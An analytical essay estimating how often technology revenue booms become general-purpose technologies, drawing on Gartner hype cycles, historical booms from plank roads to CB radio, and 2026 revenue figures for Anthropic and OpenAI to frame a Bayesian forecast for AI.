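Christian Dahlen, a blogger on technology strategy, says in *The Fog of Technology* (2025) that 18% of the technologies Gartner tracks reach adoption. In *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line* (2025), he puts the figure at 31% for technologies that get as far as that peak. He explains little about how he counted, so neither figure is firm, but counting from the peak rather than the first mention nearly doubles the success rate.

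Researchers disagree about how well the charts describe what happens. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies. Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, analysed 151 technologies on the charts from 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites that study as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages. Ten years of charts seems too short a period to show this, because by Dahlen's count even the successful technologies can take 11 years or more to go from inception to adoption.

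The 31% is at best a rough guide for revenue booms. Gartner includes technologies because they get attention, and many of those have no paying customers. Technologies with fast-growing sales do have paying customers, so more of them may last. But mainstream adoption is a much easier standard to meet than becoming a general-purpose technology. For example, 3D printing is one of Mullany's few successes, and most industries manage without it.

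### How often fast-growing companies keep growing

Company accounts provide better numbers, but on how fast companies grow rather than on whether a technology becomes general-purpose. *The Base Rate Book*, published in 2016 by Michael Mauboussin and colleagues at the bank Credit Suisse, uses company records going back to 1950. It groups companies by their sales at the start of a period and counts how many achieved each rate of growth over the following years. Very fast growth is rare, especially for larger companies and over longer periods. An analyst who expects a large company to grow by 40% a year for ten years can look up how many companies of that size have done it.

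Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) found four American companies in the past fifty years whose annual revenue rose from under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years, not counting growth that came mainly from mergers. Of these, only Google later passed $100 billion a year.

| Company | Years of growth | What drove it | Later revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
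| Google | 2002–2005 | Search advertising | Passed $100 billion |
| Uber | 2014–2017 | Ride-hailing | Below $40 billion |
| Cheniere Energy | 2015–2018 | Natural gas boom | Below $40 billion |
| Moderna | Spike in 2021 | Covid vaccines | Below $40 billion |

Seven American companies grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and the group's median growth rate was about 30% a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five years. Only three companies with revenue above $10 billion had more than doubled it in a single year. Nvidia did so twice and kept growing, while revenue at Gilead Sciences and Cheniere levelled off and fell over the next two years.

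Epoch AI didn't have a full database of company revenue. It found most of the cases by asking chatbots and checked some of the answers by hand, so it probably missed obscure companies. A chatbot is more likely to name a famous success than a company that grew tenfold and collapsed, so the true share of fast growers that reached $100 billion may be lower than one in four.

A company's growth is also a poor measure of a technology's growth. Walmart, one of the seven, sells groceries and clothes. A company can also fail while its technology succeeds. The online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, and its chief executive claimed it was growing 40% a month. The company shut down in March 2001, but people kept buying toys online.

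### Four older booms

Most of the cases so far date from the past sixty years. The next four booms are older or less familiar, and people listing examples from memory tend to miss such cases. The figures come from general histories and are approximate.

Between 1847 and 1853, companies in New York State built more than 3,500 miles of plank road, according to the economic historians John Majewski, Christopher Baer and Daniel Klein. Farmers could haul heavier loads on planks than through mud, and many investors were locals who wanted the trade. But the wood rotted much sooner than the promoters had promised, and tolls didn't cover the cost of replacing it.

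**Interurban electric railways** ran light electric trains between towns. The American network was about 15,500 miles long in 1916, according to George Hilton and John Due's history of the industry. Passengers then bought cars, and nearly all the lines had closed by mid-century. The technology worked, and passengers used and paid for it every day, so it had two of the features that seemed to mark lasting revenue.

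American factories made more than a million bicycles a year in the late 1890s. Sales collapsed soon afterwards, but the industry survived and is still large worldwide. Bicycle makers also developed tyres, bearings and production methods that car makers later used, so counting the bicycle as an isolated failure would miss part of its effect.

In 1976, Americans bought roughly ten million citizens' band radios, two-way radios that many bought to chat with other drivers. Most buyers lost interest within a few years, although lorry drivers kept using them.

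None of the four became a general-purpose technology. If radio and television, which Goldfarb and Kirsch studied, are included, "failure" in this sense ranges from plank roads that rotted to an industry that dominated home entertainment for half a century.

### Solar power, electric cars and the problem of stopping too soon

A forecaster who counts failures also has to decide when a technology has failed. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in American factories were electric. By the 1930s electric cars had almost disappeared, and anyone who judged them over the next sixty years would have called them a failure. In 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, but solar power still supplied only about 0.2% of the world's electricity in 2010. By 2024 it supplied about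 7%.

Some apparent failures are unfinished cases, because their final outcome will come after the date of the count. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. Suppose there have been 20 booms, ten before 1980 and ten since 2015, and three of the older ones became general-purpose technologies, each after more than 25 years. Dividing three by 20 gives a rate of 15%, but the ten recent booms haven't had time to succeed. Counting only the older ten gives 30%.

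A forecaster also has to drop the recent successes. Otherwise a boom from 2015 would count only if it had already succeeded, which would push the success rate up.

A British forecaster who waited ten years after the 1882 boom in electric lighting to judge the technology would have wrongly counted it as a failure. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the reception of the inventor Charles Brush's arc lamps in Cleveland and London. In Cleveland, wealthy local businessmen financed the company and rarely traded the shares. London's stock exchange admitted much smaller companies and gave buyers two weeks to pay. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital, and in May shares in the British Brush company fell sharply. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the bust, and a law that followed it, for the lack of widespread electric lighting in London well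 into the 1890s.

Ten years is too short a wait to judge whether a technology has reached the second rung, but a forty-year wait would exclude every boom since the mid-1980s. Dahlen says that technologies at Gartner's peak which succeed take at least seven years on average to reach mainstream adoption. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues), a working-paper version of the study by Kalyani and colleagues, found that hiring for a new technology takes around 50 years to spread across the country. Factories did not get most of the benefit of electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

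Waiting longer to judge a boom creates another problem, because the technology that eventually succeeds may not be the one that boomed. Modern electric cars use lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first developed on a large scale for portable electronics. The electric carmakers of 1900 contributed little to these batteries. Their early sales were reasonable evidence that people wanted quiet, clean cars, but poor evidence that an electric car industry was about to grow. If a forecaster gives every boom unlimited time, no technology ever counts as a failure, because it might still come back, and the base rate becomes meaningless.

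### Toys in the denominator

A search for forgotten failures can also go too far and include products that could never have become general-purpose technologies, such as 3D television. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that in 1998 some Beanie Babies, which are small stuffed animals, sold for $5,000 each, and that Beanie Babies made up 10% of eBay's transactions. Most definitions of a revenue boom would include them. If 5 of 50 technological booms led to general-purpose technologies, adding 200 crazes for toys and gadgets would cut the rate from 10% to 2%, but a forecaster would learn nothing about technology from the lower rate.

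The same thing can happen less obviously when someone divides technologies too finely. Gartner (2017) profiled more than 1,800 technologies, services and disciplines on over 100 hype cycles. Many of them must have been parts or versions of one another. Hadoop could count as one boom, or as 30 if each of its sub-projects counted separately.

People often can't tell at the time which products are trivial. Goldfarb and Kirsch quote a 1910 history of the telephone, according to which people had found the invention "too freakish, too bizarre to be used outside the laboratory and the museum". A rule for leaving out trivial products therefore has to use facts from the time of the boom. A forecaster could count only products that businesses were buying to help them produce something, or that the makers claimed businesses would buy for that purpose. Beanie Babies and 3D television would fail that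 test. Bicycles and citizens' band radio might pass, since tradesmen and lorry drivers used them for work.

A size threshold is simpler and excludes most crazes without anyone having to judge their importance. But it also excludes technologies that are still small but might grow, such as computers in the mid-1950s.

### A range for the base rate

A rough count can combine the five successes from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list with twelve other booms: the six from nuclear power to VR headsets, the four older ones, radio and television. Five of these 17 became general-purpose technologies, or 29%. With so few cases, chance alone could move that figure a long way. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how far. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

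$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval for 5 out of 17 is 13% to 53%. The table shows how the results change under different definitions. The sizes of the older booms are rough estimates of sales or construction spending as a share of American GDP.

| Booms included | Outcome | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
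| Any size | General-purpose technology | 5 of 17 | 29% | 13–53% |
| Reached 0.1% of GDP | General-purpose technology | 5 of 11 | 45% | 21–72% |
| Reached 1% of GDP | General-purpose technology | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| Any size, outcome clear | Lasting industry | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Any size | Transformative | 0 of 17 | 0% | 0–18% |
| Any size, at least 10 years old | General-purpose technology within 10 years | 3 of 14 | 21% | 8–48% |
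| Any size, at least 40 years old | General-purpose technology within 40 years | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14–61% |

The five successes are railways, motor vehicles, electricity, computers and the internet. The lasting industries are these five plus nuclear power, expert systems, bicycles, radio and television. Hadoop, cryptocurrency and VR are too recent to classify. Ten years after the boom, railways, motor vehicles and the internet count as successes. At forty years, electricity and computers also count, but the internet is excluded because its boom is too recent.

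The 83% rate for the largest booms is mostly a product of hindsight. Electricity and computers took decades to reach 1% of GDP, and they reached it because they were succeeding. An early forecaster would have put both in a smaller size class. Only railways, motor vehicles, reactor orders and arguably the internet reached 1% of GDP during their first long booms. Three of those four became general-purpose technologies, and the exception, reactors, was the only one where the money was in orders. The interval for that three-in-four rate runs from 30% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use.

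All the rates for general-purpose technologies are also too high, because the sample still comes largely from memory and booms that led nowhere are easier to forget. The intervals account for chance but not for this bias. If there were one forgotten boom that led nowhere for every boom in the sample, the rate for booms of any size would be 5 out of 34, or 15%. With two forgotten booms for each it would be 10%, and with five it would be 5%.

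Large booms are less likely to be overlooked, but the count of 11 that reached 0.1% of GDP is certainly incomplete. Household refrigerators, synthetic fibres and video recorders probably all qualify, and none of them is on the list of general-purpose technologies. Adding one such boom for every two in the sample would lower the share that led to a general-purpose technology from 45% to about 30%, and adding two for every one would lower it to 15%.

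A reasonable estimate is therefore that 5 to 15% of all revenue booms, and 15 to 30% of those that reach 0.1% of GDP, lead to a general-purpose technology within several decades. Within ten years, the rates would be about a third lower. These ranges depend on a judgement about how many failures are missing from the record, and a proper search of trade records could raise or lower them. Counting only well-known booms gives an estimate near or above the top of the range, while counting every entry on Gartner's charts gives one well below the bottom.

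None of the 17 booms was transformative by itself, although railways contributed to the industrial revolution. The record therefore gives only an upper estimate of the chance that a boom is transformative. Adding 34 forgotten failures would lower the top of the interval from 18% to 7%, but with no successes, the data still couldn't distinguish a chance of one in twenty from one in a thousand.

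## AI revenue set against the record

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had recognised revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. The company had to disclose these figures to the US securities regulator before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its revenue run rate on 31 October was about $81 billion.

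Anthropic calculates that run rate by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. The company warns that nobody outside it has verified the data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

### What the companies earned

At the end of 2025 Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion, according to statements that Willison (2026) collected. That was almost twice its revenue for the year, because $9 billion a year is about $750 million a month, and Anthropic had started 2025 at about $85 million a month. The run rate was also too low as a forecast, since Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A run rate based on Bitmain's best quarter in 2018 would have been too high, because a collapse followed.

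OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, so its figures come from press reports about what it told investors. The table's OpenAI figures are from Asianet Newsable, and its Anthropic figures are from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) | Both ($bn) | Growth of both |
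|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | – |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 75% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 48% |

Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. But Anthropic has signed contracts that assume fast growth, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi blamed the slowdown on a few months when rivals' models were more useful, and expected growth to pick up again.

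The table partly supports Zvi. OpenAI's growth sped up in the quarter when Anthropic's slowed down, so some customers were probably switching. But switching can't explain why the two companies' combined growth fell. Anthropic's run rate rose by only about $6 billion in August and September combined, then by $10 billion in October, but one good month isn't enough to settle the matter.

OpenAI's run rate is harder to establish. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure included an adjustment for sales through cloud companies, meant to make it comparable with Anthropic's. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense,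 whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the share that Anthropic's partners keep, which is about 16 cents of each dollar of sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, they would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year to create a $20 billion gap. Either they keep a much larger share, or the $70 billion figure was wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* describes a cruder mistake, in which investors took an August figure of $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later reported.

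The choice of method matters less for Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Reducing that portion by 16% would lower total revenue by about 8%.

### Size and growth beside the earlier booms

At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about $108 billion a year in revenue. That is 0.09% of world GDP, or about 0.3% of American GDP, although Anthropic made about a third of its 2025 sales abroad. If OpenAI's foreign share was similar, American customers were spending roughly 0.2% of American GDP on the two companies' products.

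AI revenue is well above that of Coinbase in 2021 or the whole Lisp machine market. As a share of world GDP, it is about twice what buyers spent on 3D televisions, counting the full price of each set. It is similar to the cost of the reactors that entered service in 1974, but far below the cost of the reactors that American utilities ordered in 1973, which was 1.7% of GDP.

AI revenue is more unusual for its growth than for its size. Bitmain's revenue grew eighteenfold in two years and Coinbase's almost fifteenfold. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, roughly 90 times its 2024 revenue. Part of that growth came from overtaking OpenAI, so *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates together. It finds that the combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August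 2026.

### AI's score on the seven features

Fast growth was the only thing all the earlier booms had in common, so the seven features are more informative. AI does well on them, although Hadoop also did.

| Case and date | Own gains | Repeat | Use | Cheaper | Many industries | Complements | No asset price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, late 2026 | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes? | yes? | yes? |
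| Hadoop, 2017 | yes? | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AI's clearest strength is that customers use it. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude, so most of its income can't come from software that customers buy but never use.

Anthropic's customers also keep coming back. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who as a group spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left. Retention could be that high even if many customers had left, for example if ten customers spent $10 each, nine left and the last raised its spending to $900. But the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900. The bigger weakness is how new the revenue is. Almost 90% of what Anthropic has earned since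 2023 arrived in the first nine months of 2026, and many large customers can leave at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

The fact that customers pay to use AI doesn't prove that it is worth much to them. By the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, Mint reports, while the company's revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in a year. Neither figure measures productivity properly, but writing more code clearly isn't the same as producing more. Users can also misjudge the benefit. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved much since then, so the trial is better evidence about users'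 judgement than about current tools.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of using an AI model that could match a given test score was falling at least ninefold a year on most tests. OpenAI has since cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Customers' bills may still rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use much more computing than chatbots.

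More than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Smaller firms have adopted AI less widely. In a Census Bureau survey, fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, and the share is now about a fifth. Much of the spending is on programming, and investors considering Anthropic's shares asked whether Claude could expand beyond it.

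Nobody has a good total for what customers spend on complements. One sign of this spending is that more than half of Anthropic's larger customers now use both its finished applications and the platform on which they build their own software, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Building software takes engineers, so these customers are probably spending a good deal beyond Anthropic's fees.

AI revenue didn't obviously follow share prices in the autumn of 2026. Prospective investors' estimates of Anthropic's value began to fall in October, when its revenue run rate rose by $10 billion. But some AI customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, so a long fall in share prices would hurt them.

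### Who is paying

It is harder to tell whether customers pay out of their own gains. Anthropic's customers nearly cover its costs, as it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion. Its net loss was $104 billion, mostly because its rising valuation increased the value of notes it had sold to investors, which counts as a loss in its accounts. Computing cost it 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

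Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so its customers paid less than half of its costs. As with the turnkey reactors, its prices don't show what customers would pay if the seller had to break even.

Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, though none provided more than 10%. Its revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two customers accounted for 12% each. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that were training models on Claude's answers. These customers may be getting good value, but Anthropic has good reason to cut them off.

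Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Amazon and Google invested in the company, sell it computing and resell Claude. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies invested another $26 billion when it listed, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. Suppliers can therefore record sales to Anthropic that their own investments paid for.

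Circular payments haven't yet inflated Anthropic's sales much. By June 2026 the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so customers' payments must have covered most of its computing bills. Circular payments are a bigger concern for the years ahead.

### $900 billion of computing

Anthropic has committed about $901 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion falls due within a year and $452 billion by the end of 2030, and most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

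Anthropic can get out of some of these commitments. For example, it can cancel a contract with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice. But it must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

Anthropic's computing commitments to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, the company would need to earn an average of about $190 billion a year, or 2.4 times its October run rate. It could reach that average while growing much more slowly than it has recently, but it would be in trouble if revenue levelled off in 2027. American utilities were in a similar position when they ordered reactors years ahead on the assumption that demand would keep growing.

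The commitments are weak evidence of demand. They show what Anthropic's managers expect, and for its suppliers they are orders, the kind of figure that misled people about nuclear power.

### Updating the base rate

A forecaster can combine the base rate with AI's scores by using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if AI is becoming a general-purpose technology than if it isn't. In the scoring of past cases, the pair "repeat purchase and complements" appeared in all three successes and in one of the six other booms, Hadoop, which gives a ratio of 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6. With so few cases, adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each group is safer, and gives (4/5) ÷ (2/8) = 3.2. The true ratio may be lower still, because anyone choosing the features already knew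 how the cases had turned out, so 5 is a generous estimate and 2 is a cautious one.

Starting from a base rate of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, a ratio of 5 gives

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 = \frac{5}{9} \qquad\qquad \frac{5}{5+9} \approx 36\%$$

The base rate for all booms was 5 to 15%, but for booms that passed 0.1% of American GDP, as AI has, it was 15 to 30%.

| Prior chance | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 |
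|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 25% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 43% | 56% |
| 30% | 46% | 56% | 68% |

The bottom right-hand corner probably counts some of the evidence twice. Booms often get large because customers keep paying, so a forecaster who raises the prior because of AI's size shouldn't also raise it by the full amount for repeat purchases. Based on revenue alone, a 25% to 55% chance that AI becomes a general-purpose technology seems reasonable. Other evidence, such as the spread of machine learning in job postings, could justify a higher figure.

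The prior probability that AI will leave a lasting industry is higher. Ten of the 14 earlier booms with a clear outcome left one, but counting forgotten failures would lower that rate, so 50% is a fair prior. The features are weaker evidence here, because nuclear power and expert systems both lasted despite poor scores. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises the chance to 67%. This is probably too low for a technology that already has over $100 billion in annual revenue, since if the industry shrank by 90%, it would still be larger than most of the earlier ones.

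### Why revenue says little about transformation or dates

None of the earlier booms was transformative by itself, so no one can compare the early revenue of transformative technologies with that of other technologies. The features of AI revenue can support the case for transformative AI only indirectly, by making it more likely that AI will reach the level of impact just below transformative.

Suppose AI's revenue raises the estimated chance that AI becomes a general-purpose technology from 10% to 36%, and the share of such technologies that turn out to be transformative stays the same. The chance that AI is transformative then also rises 3.6-fold. Someone who started at 5% would move to 18%, and someone who started at 0.1% would move to 0.36%, so the first person's estimate would still be fifty times the second's.

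Revenue is no better as a guide to when AI might transform the economy. Starting from the two companies' third-quarter rate, sales would equal today's world GDP in a little over six years if they tripled annually, in ten years if they doubled, and in 17 years if they grew by 50% a year. A similar calculation by You and Bye, which they call very naive, is meant to show that growth must slow within about six years unless AI reshapes the economy first. But that is true of anything that triples every year, and the calculation doesn't show which will happen.

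Falling prices make it harder to date AI's adoption from revenue, because revenue can stay flat while use grows. The investor Vinod Khosla argues for counting tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, instead of revenue. He has a stake in OpenAI, which has been cutting prices, but his objection to revenue is fair. Token counts, however, can overstate that growth, because they also rise when models produce needlessly long output.

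### Another growth curve, or a plateau

Epoch AI's You and Bye suggest that AI's growth may be a stack of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. ChatGPT started one in late 2022, and OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. Coding agents started another around the end of 2025, when they became reliable enough for much more work. From a distance, a series of such curves looks like one exponential, but only as long as new curves keep starting.

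They therefore ask how much growth comes from better models and how much from more people adopting existing ones. Growth from adoption eventually ends, whereas better models may keep opening new markets. They think that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again. That is a strong claim about the industry's size, but it could be true even if AI had little effect outside that industry.

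The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue as one input to its forecast of when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Its model estimates how much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, this will take. The group previously based that estimate on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. In August 2026 it added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

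They prefer the method based on speed, which at least measures something close to the event being forecast. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, programmers will be five times as fast after 18 months. A revenue method requires an assumption about what sales would be when AI can replace programmers, and a price war or a rival's better model could change sales without changing what AI can do.

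Sceptics expect growth to level off sooner. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, sees no chance that Anthropic will meet its revenue projections, as Zvi reports. The fund manager Dan Niles says that price competition is increasing while growth slows and margins fall. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, about a twelfth of its market value after the first day of trading. Anthropic itself warns investors that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

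Most of these objections concern the sellers' profits rather than AI's usefulness. If open-source models became nearly as good as Claude, Anthropic's revenue could fall while its former customers got the same work done for less. Hadoop's vendors went through something like this. A plateau in revenue would be good evidence against AI as a general-purpose technology only if use stopped growing too.

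### Can AI leave the class by speeding up its own development?

Some people argue that none of these comparisons apply because AI, unlike reactors, can help build better versions of itself. Zvi reads this as Anthropic's core business plan. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more computing, which improves the models further.

Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Computers became a general-purpose technology, but economic growth did not take off. The stronger version of the self-improvement argument is that AI could replace researchers instead of just helping them, which none of the earlier technologies could do.

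The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI development is an estimate by METR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier and now expect AI to outperform human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

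A doubling in the rate of progress is a large effect, but much smaller than the 45-fold increase in code. One likely reason is that other parts of the work limit the pace. If writing code took half of a research team's time and AI made it instantaneous, the team would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to design experiments and wait for the results.

A faster pace today also doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. Successive generations would then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into five years. But if each generation also takes 30% more work than the last, each takes 4% longer to build (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). AI would be speeding up research in both cases. Researchers would need estimates like METR's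 over several years and from more than one company to tell which case applies.

The argument doesn't justify ignoring the base rate for the lower two rungs, because an AI industry has to win and keep customers like any other. The argument matters much more for transformation, where the record gave little more than an upper limit on the probability. Someone convinced by it has good reason to start with a probability well above one in a thousand, but that reason comes from measurements of research speed, and Anthropic's sales add very little to it.
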